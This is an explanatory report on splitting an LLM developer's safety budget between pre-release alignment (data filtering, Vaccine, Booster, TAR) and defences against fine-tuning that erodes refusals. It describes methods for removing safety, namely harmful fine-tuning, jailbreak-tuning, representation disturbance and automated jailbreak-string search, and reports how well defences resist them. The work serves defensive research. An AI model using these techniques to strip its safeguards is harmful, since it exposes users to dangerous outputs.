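# Dividing a safety budget between pre-release alignment and fine-tuning defences

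## What is the developer dividing, and between which stages?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Before releasing a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind products such as ChatGPT, companies train it to refuse dangerous requests. Many then let customers fine-tune the model, for example to answer insurance questions or write code in a house style. The customer's training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and the refusals depend on those same weights. A developer can therefore divide its safety budget between work on the model before release and tools that protect each version a customer makes from it.

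Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on the safety of one new model, which it expects a few thousand businesses to fine-tune. One of them sells homework help to secondary schools and wants a patient tutor. This scale is realistic. OpenAI opened fine-tuning of its GPT-3.5 model to customers in August 2023, and by April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). Lin Qiao, co-founder of the fine-tuning host Fireworks AI, claims in Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026) that some of its customers retune once a week, once a day or even every few hours. Money for the safety of the released model is spent once and covers every customer, including the tutoring firm. A check on a training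 job protects only that job, so somebody has to pay for a new check each time a customer retunes.

### From pretraining to the classroom

The tutor begins as a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text that includes dangerous material. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trace the whole problem to pretraining, because the safety training that follows suppresses the harmful knowledge without removing it.

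That safety training uses two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts together with the answers it wants, and the training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Written out, it looks for the change in weights Δθ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where θ stands for the current weights, *s* for the standing instructions given to the model, *u* for the user's message, *a* for the desired answer and *m* for the number of examples. For safety, the developer pairs harmful questions with refusals.

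Preference training instead uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with which answer is better, and shifts probability towards the better answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate scoring model to many of these labels, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a scoring model.

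After the developer releases the model, the tutoring firm fine-tunes it on a few thousand transcripts of good lessons. The usual method is again supervised fine-tuning, using the same formula but replacing the developer's refusals with the firm's transcripts. To save money, the firm will probably choose LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the firm trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight and costs more, but it can raise accuracy further on demanding tasks, according to the *Cortex Training* product page from Snowflake, which sells both.

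After that, pupils start asking the tutor questions. The developer does not normally repeat its safety training first. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because the full set of safety examples is too large to run again for every job, and because a second round of safety training can damage the skill the customer has just paid for. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) point out in *SafeTuneBed* that a provider that skips this step assumes the refusals will survive whatever the customer does.

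### Where the defences sit on the path

Researchers sort the methods for making that assumption true by when they act. An alignment-stage defence changes the developer's own safety training, before the tutoring firm is involved. Several of these methods simulate a harmful fine-tuning step during safety training and adjust the weights until such a step has little effect. A fine-tuning-stage defence acts during the firm's job. The host might mix refusals in with the lesson transcripts (safety-data mixing), penalise weights for moving too far from the released model, or filter the transcripts beforehand. Post-fine-tuning repair corrects the finished tutor, for instance by deleting weights that contribute to harmful answers, or by trimming the firm's update to avoid directions that reduce safety.

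In a table of 38 selected defences, Huang and colleagues place 11 at the alignment stage, 17 during fine-tuning and 9 after it. The remaining defence filters the pretraining text, and they count pretraining as a separate stage. In a developer's budget, it belongs with the other pre-release spending.

That pre-release spending covers more than alignment-stage defences. Most of it goes on ordinary refusal training, which would be worth paying for even if no customer ever fine-tuned the model, whereas an alignment-stage defence is useful only if one does. So the developer has to divide the budget between pre-release work and the rest, and then divide the pre-release share between making the model safe at release and making that safety last. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off in alignment-stage defences. The developer pays for them once, but the protection is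 static and may fail against a customer who trains for longer or with larger steps than the developer anticipated.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data can also damage a model's safety. They took OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which both had safety training, and trained each for a single pass on widely used public data sets. Alpaca and Dolly consist of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to talk about images. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning, with 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that received a 5, the most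 harmful grade.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The "before" figures differ within a model because each data set came with its own standing instructions, which the team kept the same for the "before" and "after" tests. The loss was greater for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories.

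The training formula largely explains this. It includes only the customer's examples and has no term that penalises the loss of refusals, so the weights can change in any way that makes those examples more probable. Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for why these changes tend to hurt safety, without deciding between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The other is a conflict between aims, in which thousands of examples where the right response is always to help push a model towards helping, whatever the question. Huang and colleagues' measurements fit the forgetting explanation. As they raised the proportion of harmful examples in the training data, the model fitted its original safety examples less and less well, and its internal representations of those examples moved further from where safety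 training had put them. But those runs varied the harmful content, so they don't settle what happens when the data are clean.

In some cases, a developer can expect an ordinary customer to cause less erosion than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues also report that harmful answers hardly increased when they trained a safety-trained Llama-2-7B only on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled "positive" or "negative". They had deliberately picked a small learning rate (the size of each training step) that kept the damage low. Qi and colleagues found that larger steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the erosion worse, while extra passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Alpaca and Dolly teach a general habit of doing as asked, which sorting film reviews doesn't. A tutor that answers any question a pupil types is probably closer to Alpaca.

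The 2023 figures are now dated. OpenAI is due to withdraw what remains of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026, and the 31.8% figure is not a forecast for a current model. The basic finding, that fine-tuning on benign data can erode safety, is why the later stages need a budget.

### Who runs the training, and for whom

In hosted fine-tuning, the tutoring firm uploads its transcripts, and the provider picks the algorithm, runs the job and keeps the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service, they could set only the number of passes through the data. The provider can therefore put a defence at any of the three stages. As of March 2025, for example, Microsoft rejected training jobs whose data contained harmful content above a set severity, and tested the finished model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it.

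In an open-weight release, all of that control passes to whoever downloads the weights. The developer can still write a fine-tuning-stage defence and give it away, but can't make anyone use it. Only the pre-release work is certain to reach every user, and users are free to train it away.

Much commercial fine-tuning now falls between these two cases. Crusoe, a cloud company, trains open-weight models on customers' data and returns the weights, which customers can run anywhere, according to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026). Such a host could screen the data and repair the model, but it did not do the original safety training, and it loses control of the weights once they leave its servers. The safety budget is then split between the model's developer and the host, and neither gets the full benefit of what it spends.

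OpenAI, which made purely hosted fine-tuning familiar, is phasing it out. Its *Deprecations* page lists three cutoffs for starting new fine-tuning jobs: May 7, 2026 for organisations that had never fine-tuned, July 2 for those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and January 6, 2027 for all remaining customers. Microsoft, by contrast, extended support for fine-tuning some of the same models. In February, davevoutila (2026) announced on Microsoft's Foundry blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that current customers could continue training both.

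Customers also differ in what their data contains and what they intend. A benign customer has clean data and no wish to weaken the model's safety. The risk there is the unnoticed loss of safety that Qi and colleagues measured. They give the example of developers who build a chatbot for high-school students and rely too heavily on the model's original safety training. A careless customer has harmful examples in the data without knowing it, perhaps because the tutoring firm copied answers from a public forum and nobody read them all. A deliberate misuser wants to remove the model's refusals. In the 2023 tests, training on a small set of openly harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst grade to about 90% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, far higher than any figure in the table.

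Huang and colleagues consider accidental contamination more common than attack. They also describe an attacker who corrupts a hosted model to get the provider into legal trouble. The mix of customers affects how the budget should be divided, because a defence that works on one group can be useless for another. A filter on training data may catch the careless customer's forum answers. It has nothing to catch in the benign customer's data, yet fine-tuning on that data can still weaken the model's refusals. The deliberate misuser can disguise data to get past a host's filter, and faces no filter when fine-tuning downloaded weights.

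### What the budget consists of

The budget includes compute and data. The developer needs compute for safety training, for any extra work during customers' fine-tuning jobs, and for testing the results. Most defences need harmful questions paired with refusals, and many alignment-stage methods also need harmful questions paired with harmful answers, so that the developer can simulate what it is defending against. The developer also has to set aside separate data for testing, since a defence will look better than it is if it is tested on examples used to develop it.

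The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Staff have to write and check the safety examples, choose each defence's settings, investigate the jobs a filter stops, and respond to customers who complain that their jobs were wrongly stopped. Huang and colleagues' table lists defences by stage, data set, training method and type of base model, but has no column for labour. A developer would have to estimate labour from its own records.

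The last item is lost capability, which doesn't appear on an invoice. Safety measures can make a model worse at its job, and who is affected depends on the stage. If an alignment-stage defence makes the released model slightly worse at mathematics, it affects every user, including those who never fine-tune. If safety-data mixing makes the tutor slightly worse at mathematics, the loss is confined to the tutoring firm, which may switch to a host that doesn't mix in safety data.

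### How researchers measure the results

Tests of these defences often use three measures. One is the harmfulness score, the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer judged unsafe, so lower is safer. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. Qi and colleagues use "harmfulness score" for the average grade on their 1-to-5 scale, and their "harmfulness rate", the figure in the table above, is closer to the share defined here. Some teams judge answers with a classifier trained to flag unsafe text, and others ask a large model for a grade. Hossain and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that counts every answer without a refusal keyword as a success for the attacker. That rule counts even gibberish as a safety failure, which is one reason to be wary of comparing percentages across papers.

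The StrongREJECT score deals with the gibberish problem by grading, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly a model complies with a forbidden request. A refusal scores 0, and a vague or useless answer scores close to 0. A damaged model that has stopped refusing but no longer makes sense can therefore get a low StrongREJECT score even when a keyword count makes it look dangerous.

Task accuracy is the share of the customer's own problems that the fine-tuned model gets right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that many of these papers use, it is the share of correct final answers. A defence has to keep the harmfulness score low while leaving task accuracy close to what it would be without the defence. High accuracy doesn't show that the model is safe, though. When Huang and colleagues mixed more and more harmful examples into a customer's data, the harmfulness score rose and task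 accuracy barely changed, so a tutoring firm that checked only the model's mathematics answers would not notice the problem.

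## What can be done before release to make safety last through fine-tuning?

A developer can't count on the tutoring firm to notice lost refusals, so it wants to hand over a model that stays safe through fine-tuning without the customer's help. This work can begin with the choice of pretraining text, before the model has learned to answer questions.

### Filtering the pretraining text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep harmful knowledge out of a model from the start, instead of suppressing it after pretraining. They focused on biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling dangerous information, they measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related facts that are harmless in themselves.

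Their filter has two steps. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% pass this step, which takes almost no compute. ModernBERT, a small language model, then checks the rest and discards any that look like weapons-related rather than ordinary biology. A stricter version of the filter skips ModernBERT and discards every document the blocklist flags, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

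The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In one version of the exam, the model judges each answer separately, so it can't find the right one by comparing the options. The model trained without filtering got 36% of these questions right, and the one trained with strict filtering got 24%, about the same as guessing. When the models could see all four options, the drop was smaller, from 43% to 35%. The average across general benchmarks hardly changed (56.1% without the filter, 55.5% with it).

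The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of papers on the subject, over 10,000 training steps. By their estimate, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards that a developer can add after pretraining. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity when it processes harmful text.

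O'Brien and colleagues also ran a gentler test, which is more relevant to the tutoring firm. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the filtered subject. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even though the fine-tuning was not an attack. The filtered models' scores did not change.

The team admits that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 can run a few thousand more. They think good training text is the scarcer resource, and point out that WMDP's data sets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. So filtering probably won't stop a well-funded group with its own biologists, but it does remove the easy route of using a short round of fine-tuning to revive something the model had already learned.

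Building the filter and running both steps over all the text took only 0.83% as much compute as training the model, or 0.61% when ModernBERT was run only on the documents for the last phase of training. About two thirds of the 0.83% was used by a larger model that wrote and labelled practice examples for the filter, and that part shouldn't grow with the size of the model the developer is training. But these percentages apply only if the developer is about to pretrain a model anyway. A developer that already has a pretrained model would have to pretrain a new one.

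Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely fixed this, but no combination of defences held up when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They also mixed false biology into the training text to try to make the missing facts harder to learn, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

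### Rewriting harmful text with context

In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), filtering out everything unpleasant, rather than only weapons biology, made a model with 1.7 billion parameters less safe.

They first graded web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. A small Llama model rewrote text graded 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining what was harmful about them. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. The worst text, graded 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. The team then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.

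They also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag near such material. The model can then produce answers with a method called SafeBeam, which drafts several continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

Each model then had ordinary instruction and refusal training, followed by fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which is close to what the tutoring firm would do. The standard model and the safety-pretrained model both had harmfulness scores near zero before the fine-tuning, but their scores were far apart afterwards. A developer testing them at release would therefore have seen little difference between them.

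| Pretraining data | Harmfulness score after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with grade 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

The refusal dialogues lowered the score by 8.5 points and moral education lowered it by 5.1, although Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain. Because they added the ingredients in a fixed order, the table doesn't show what moral education would achieve without the refusals. Their test on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful found no increase in over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, though their introduction mentions a modest one.

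O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing harmful text works for weapons biology but backfires here because the developer is trying to remove knowledge in the first case and a tendency in the second. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. A model needs no rare facts to be willing to help with a cruel message, and it may need some acquaintance with cruelty to recognise what it should decline. This explanation is a guess that fits both sets of results, and nobody has tested it directly by filtering for knowledge and for tendencies in the same model. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models from the *Safety Pretraining* project did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones.

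If the guess is right, a developer should filter out a few narrow areas of dangerous knowledge and rewrite most other harmful text. Rewriting is the larger job, as the team generated over 100 billion tokens of new text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic text to an existing pretraining mix. This has only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and there is no obvious need to filter the rest of the mix.

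### When to introduce the safety data

Maini and colleagues also tried adding the warning tags only during instruction training, after normal pretraining. The harmfulness score after fine-tuning on GSM8K was then about 30%, almost four times as high as with tags in pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that adding safety data as early as possible was not best for ordinary use, although Maini and colleagues' result might suggest otherwise.

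The team, which overlaps with Maini's, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One group trained from the start on a mix that included the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Two other groups began with safe text only and switched to the mix after 20% of the tokens (120 billion) or 60% (360 billion). A fourth group saw only safe text throughout. The team ran the comparison with and without the warning tags.

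They tested the models after pretraining, after identical instruction and refusal training, and after one pass through GSM8K. At each stage they generated answers with SafeBeam and with standard decoding, which picks each next token at random from the ten most probable, favouring the likelier ones. The table shows which starting point gave the safest answers.

| Stage of the model | Standard decoding | SafeBeam |
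|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |

The best time to start changes a little between training stages. Starting at 60% did well until the mathematics training (GSM8K), after which an earlier start was better. How the model generates its answers matters more than the stage, since with SafeBeam, starting immediately was best every time. Sam and colleagues give the harmfulness scores only as graphs, and at one point they name both 0% and 20% as good choices after GSM8K. The difference between those two is probably not worth spending much money on.

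Pretraining on safe-only text was again a poor choice, and with standard decoding it produced the least safe pretrained model. Sam and colleagues describe this condition as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. That is misleading, because *Deep Ignorance* removed text on one area of biology and left the internet's other unpleasant content in place.

A developer's choice would depend on who runs the finished tutor. A provider that hosts it can apply SafeBeam to every answer and has reason to start at 0%. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave SafeBeam out, so the standard-decoding column is the relevant one for an open-weight release, and it supports starting at about 20%.

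The researchers also used an automated search to find strings of text that make the model comply when added to a harmful request. Against these strings, SafeBeam worked best on models whose safety data started at 20% or 60%, so a provider worried about determined attackers would have some reason to wait before introducing safety data after all. With standard decoding, the timing of safety data made no noticeable difference to this attack.

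The effects on usefulness were small. Average accuracy on seven ordinary benchmarks was 37.2% for the immediate start, 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for safe-only text. An early start also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under standard decoding. Under SafeBeam, an early start led to somewhat more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful.

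Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may do better if it learns language and general facts first, and can then attach the safety lessons to ideas it already has. They also suggest that, for SafeBeam, a model needs long practice at connecting the tag with harmful text. They have some evidence for the second idea. When they trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe passages using only the model's internal activity, it worked best on models that had seen the tags from the beginning.

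In the experiment, starting earlier also means seeing more safety data, so timing and quantity change together. The researchers acknowledge this problem but reply that more safety data did not steadily produce safer models. That is true, but it would also be true if safety peaked at a certain amount of data. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens and change only when they arrive. Such tests are expensive, since each pretraining run occupied 32 high-end GPUs for six to seven days.

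These are also very weak models by current standards. None solved more than 8% of the GSM8K problems after pretraining, and 20% may not be the right moment for a model hundreds of times larger. Frontier developers may know more. Several had mentioned filtering their pretraining data by August 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues report that none had explained in detail what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

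### Vaccine: practising with disturbed embeddings

A developer can still change a model's safety training after pretraining. The best-known alignment-stage defences date from 2024. Most of them simulate the damage from later fine-tuning, but they differ in what they simulate.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) simulates a shift in the model's embeddings. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it to the next layer. These embeddings are the internal representations that drifted in the measurements from the survey of harmful fine-tuning described earlier, which the same team worked on. If the embeddings drift far enough, the later layers may no longer detect that a request should be refused.

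Vaccine therefore adds a disturbance to the embeddings during safety training and asks the model to refuse regardless. Its objective is

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where *w* stands for the weights, *x* for a harmful prompt, *y* for the safe answer, and *N* for the number of such pairs. The loss 𝓛 is high when the model finds the safe answer improbable. The disturbance ε contains one shift for the embedding at each layer, and ρ limits their combined size. The inner "max" looks for the disturbance that does most harm to the safe answers, while the outer "min" looks for weights that give safe answers in spite of it.

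Finding the exact worst disturbance would take too long, so Vaccine estimates it. In each training step, the method:

1. runs a batch of safety examples through the model and calculates the gradient at every layer, meaning the direction in which a small change to the embedding would raise the loss fastest;
2. shifts each layer's embedding in that direction, with a combined length of ρ;
3. runs the same batch again with the shifts in place, and updates the weights to make the safe answers more probable.

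For layer *l*, with embedding *e*, the shift is

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\|(\nabla_{e_1}\mathcal{L},\dots,\nabla_{e_L}\mathcal{L})\|}$$

The denominator is the length of all *L* layers' gradients combined, so the layers where a shift does the most damage get most of the disturbance. After training, the developer removes the disturbance and releases the weights as normal.

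In the original tests on models such as Llama 2, OPT and Vicuna, Vaccine lowered the harmfulness score by up to 9.8 percentage points compared with ordinary safety training, but it also reduced task accuracy by up to 1.8%. This was a useful early result, but those models are now several generations old. Vaccine also needs a lot of GPU memory to store the gradients and shifts for every layer. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) uses less memory by disturbing only some of the layers.

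Vaccine's results apply more to the careless customer than to the benign one, because Huang and colleagues measured the improvement when the customer's data included harmful examples. In their experiments, fine-tuning on clean data did not seriously weaken ordinary safety training, so Vaccine had little room to improve safety. The GSM8K experiments with safety pretraining are more direct evidence about a firm whose transcripts contain only good lessons.

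### Booster: slowing down a harmful step

Booster, from largely the same team, imitates a change in the weights instead of the embeddings, using harmful answers alongside the usual safety examples. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, set out its update rule, which corresponds to the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}_s(\theta)+\lambda\left[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)-\mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta-\epsilon\,\frac{g_h}{\|g_h\|}\right)\right]$$

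Here θ stands for the weights, 𝓛ₛ is the loss on safe answers and 𝓛ₕ is the loss on harmful answers. The gradient *gₕ* measures how the harmful loss changes with the weights, so moving the weights against it makes harmful answers more probable. The number ε is the size of the simulated step.

The bracket measures how much one simulated harmful step would lower the loss on harmful answers. If the step lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the bracket is 0.6. Booster looks for weights from which the same step would lower the loss only to, say, 2.9, which makes the bracket 0.1. The customer's harmful examples can still make the model more harmful, but each training step on them should have less effect. The developer uses λ to set how much weight this goal gets relative to fitting the safe answers.

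In practice, the method calculates the harmful gradient, takes the simulated step, calculates the gradient again from the new position, and puts the weights back. It then updates the weights using

$$g_{\text{final}}=g_s+\lambda\,(g_h-\tilde{g}_h)$$

where *gₛ* is the ordinary safety gradient and *g̃ₕ* is the harmful gradient after the simulated step. This treats the simulated step as fixed, and so avoids the much more expensive calculation of how the step itself would change with the weights.

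Booster's weakness is that it accounts for only one step of fine-tuning. A customer's training job takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and weights that slow harmful learning at the first step may no longer do so by the fiftieth.

### TAR and RepNoise

TAR, short for tamper-resistant safeguards, looks further ahead. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues designed it in 2024 for open-weight models. In simplified form, the objective is

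$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here, *a* is one simulated fine-tuning attack from a collection 𝓐, and *a*(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. The first loss is high if the model is unsafe after the attack. The second is high if the model, before any attack, has lost abilities the developer wants to keep. The two λ values set the balance between the two losses.

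TAR trains a model against repeated simulated attacks. The developer starts with a model that already has some safeguard, fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful data for many steps, and checks how unsafe the copy has become. The developer then works out which change to the copy's weights would make it safer, applies that change to the original model along with a correction that protects ordinary abilities, and discards the copy. This repeats with a new attack each time. Applying the copy's change to the original is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would require tracing the effect of every weight through the entire simulated attack.

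TAR takes a lot of compute because it simulates so many attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly for this reason. They also considered it delicate, and earlier independent tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged unrelated abilities.

RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues also published in 2024, trains the model's internal representations of harmful text to look like random noise, while preserving its behaviour on harmless text. This leaves less structure for later harmful fine-tuning to build on. The method needs no simulated attack. Pretraining filters have a similar aim, but RepNoise has to scramble information that the model has already learned.

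### Do Vaccine and Booster work better together?

Vaccine protects embeddings and Booster protects weights, so a developer might hope to get both benefits from one round of safety training. Akram and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with VaccineBooster, which replaces the safety gradient *gₛ* in Booster's update with the gradient that Vaccine calculates under disturbance. The developer does all the extra computation before release.

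They gave Llama-2-7B three passes of safety training with Vaccine, Booster or both. The training used 5,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and the methods that include Booster also used 1,000 harmful examples. Then they fine-tuned each model on 500 examples, all harmful, and asked it ten harmful questions. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores for safer content. The combined method has two rows because they trained and tested it twice with the same settings.

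| Safety training | Refusals after the attack | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine alone | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster alone | 50% | 0.401 |
| Combination, first run | 20% | 0.315 |
| Combination, second run | 40% | 0.329 |

Before the attack, every model refused all ten questions. Afterwards, the models combining Vaccine and Booster produced the least harmful content but refused less often than the model with Booster alone. Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which Vaccine's disturbance mainly affects what the model writes and Booster mainly preserves its tendency to refuse.

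The first half of that claim has some support. When they raised the disturbance setting ρ from 0.5 to 4, the moderation score fell from 0.340 to 0.221, although not steadily. The second half has much less support. When they raised Booster's setting λ a thousandfold, the refusal rate stayed between 30% and 40%. The difference between 50% and 20% is five refusals against two out of ten, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35 in their test). They estimate that reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about forty questions for each method.

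A low moderation score could also come from vague or incoherent answers, and the team did not measure whether the models could still do useful work. They did not include a model with only ordinary safety training, so the results can't show how much any of the three methods helped.

The Vaccine half of the experiment also differs from the original. Huang, Hu and Liu limit the combined size of the shifts across all layers, whereas the new paper's formula gives each layer a shift of size ρ. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so the same ρ makes the total disturbance about √32 (5.7) times as large. A developer who took a good value of ρ from one paper and used it in the other's method would therefore train with a much larger or smaller disturbance.

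No one has yet shown that the two methods reinforce each other. A developer could reasonably test the combination on its own model, with far more questions and an ordinary safety-trained model for comparison. The test should also use realistic customer data, because very few customers will upload 500 harmful examples and nothing else, and a filter on a hosted service would have a good chance of catching one who did.

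## How much pre-release protection survives attempts to remove it?

The team that designs a defence usually also designs its test. When Hossain and colleagues compared 24 recent defences for *SafeTuneBed*, they found that more than 60% of the designers had used a combination of data sets that nobody else used. A developer can't use those results to rank the defences. A follow-up project, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), put each of 21 open-weight models through the same attempts to remove its safety.

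### Testing like a persistent attacker

The 21 models belong to the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and each has at most 8 billion parameters. They include pretrained models, the released models built from them, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence.

The team used nine classes of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, either with all the weights or with LoRA. Six use harmful data: plain fine-tuning (again with all the weights or with LoRA), fine-tuning in a second language, and three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with a particular kind of manipulative prompt. The last leaves the weights unchanged and disturbs the model's internal representations while it answers.

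For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the team made 40 attempts, using a search program to choose new training settings based on earlier results. A single failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the attacker may have trained too gently, and someone who has downloaded the weights can try again as often as they like without being noticed. Attacks that disturb the model's internal representations took seven to eight times as much computing as fine-tuning attacks, so the team used one fixed setting for them. The fairly mild results of these attacks, at least on the larger models, may therefore understate the danger.

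To limit lost ability, the team also threw out any attempt that cut a model's accuracy by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%. From the remaining attempts, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score.

Without the limit, the search can select a model that has lost much of its ability. When the team searched only for the highest harmfulness, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, not far above guessing. A model in that state may agree to anything, but it would be little use to someone who wanted competent help with something dangerous. MMLU-Pro also seems to be a fair proxy for other abilities. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions each fell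 by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases.

Even with the limit in place, all 21 models had worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74 out of 1, so they gave fairly full and convincing answers to most of the forbidden requests. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no added defence, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

An attacker can do nearly as well with plain harmful fine-tuning as with the most effective form of jailbreak-tuning. Across the models, plain fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning.

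### TAR and CRL

Two of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did somewhat better than the original. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. It also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before any tampering from about 0.45 to about 0.18.

Part of that loss comes from formatting. The TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers, although the prompt asked for one. But when the team had another model grade the answers by their content, accuracy rose only to 24%. TAR's designers had reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an older and easier exam.

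After malicious tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of requests on average, whereas the undefended model refused 10%. TAR therefore preserves some refusals, and it doesn't look safer only because the model has become too weak to give a good harmful answer. But few developers would accept the loss of capability. The tutoring firm would be starting from a much less capable model, and so would every customer who never intended to tamper with anything.

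CRL (contrastive representation learning) trains a model to cluster its internal representations of harmful prompts, so that it can't tell the prompts apart well enough to answer in detail. After benign fine-tuning, the CRL model scored 0.26 and the undefended model 0.35, where lower is safer. Under malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85, with worst cases of 0.87 for CRL and 0.88 for the undefended model. CRL's MMLU-Pro accuracy stayed at about 0.45, so the improvement after benign fine-tuning came with little loss of ability.

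The benign result is the relevant one for the tutoring firm, and it makes CRL look quite attractive. But the absolute numbers are probably too pessimistic for such a firm. The team searched for the most harmful of 40 attempts even in the benign classes, while a real customer picks settings that produce good lessons. The harmless data also came from books, not tutoring transcripts. I don't expect either difference to favour CRL or the undefended model, but nobody has checked.

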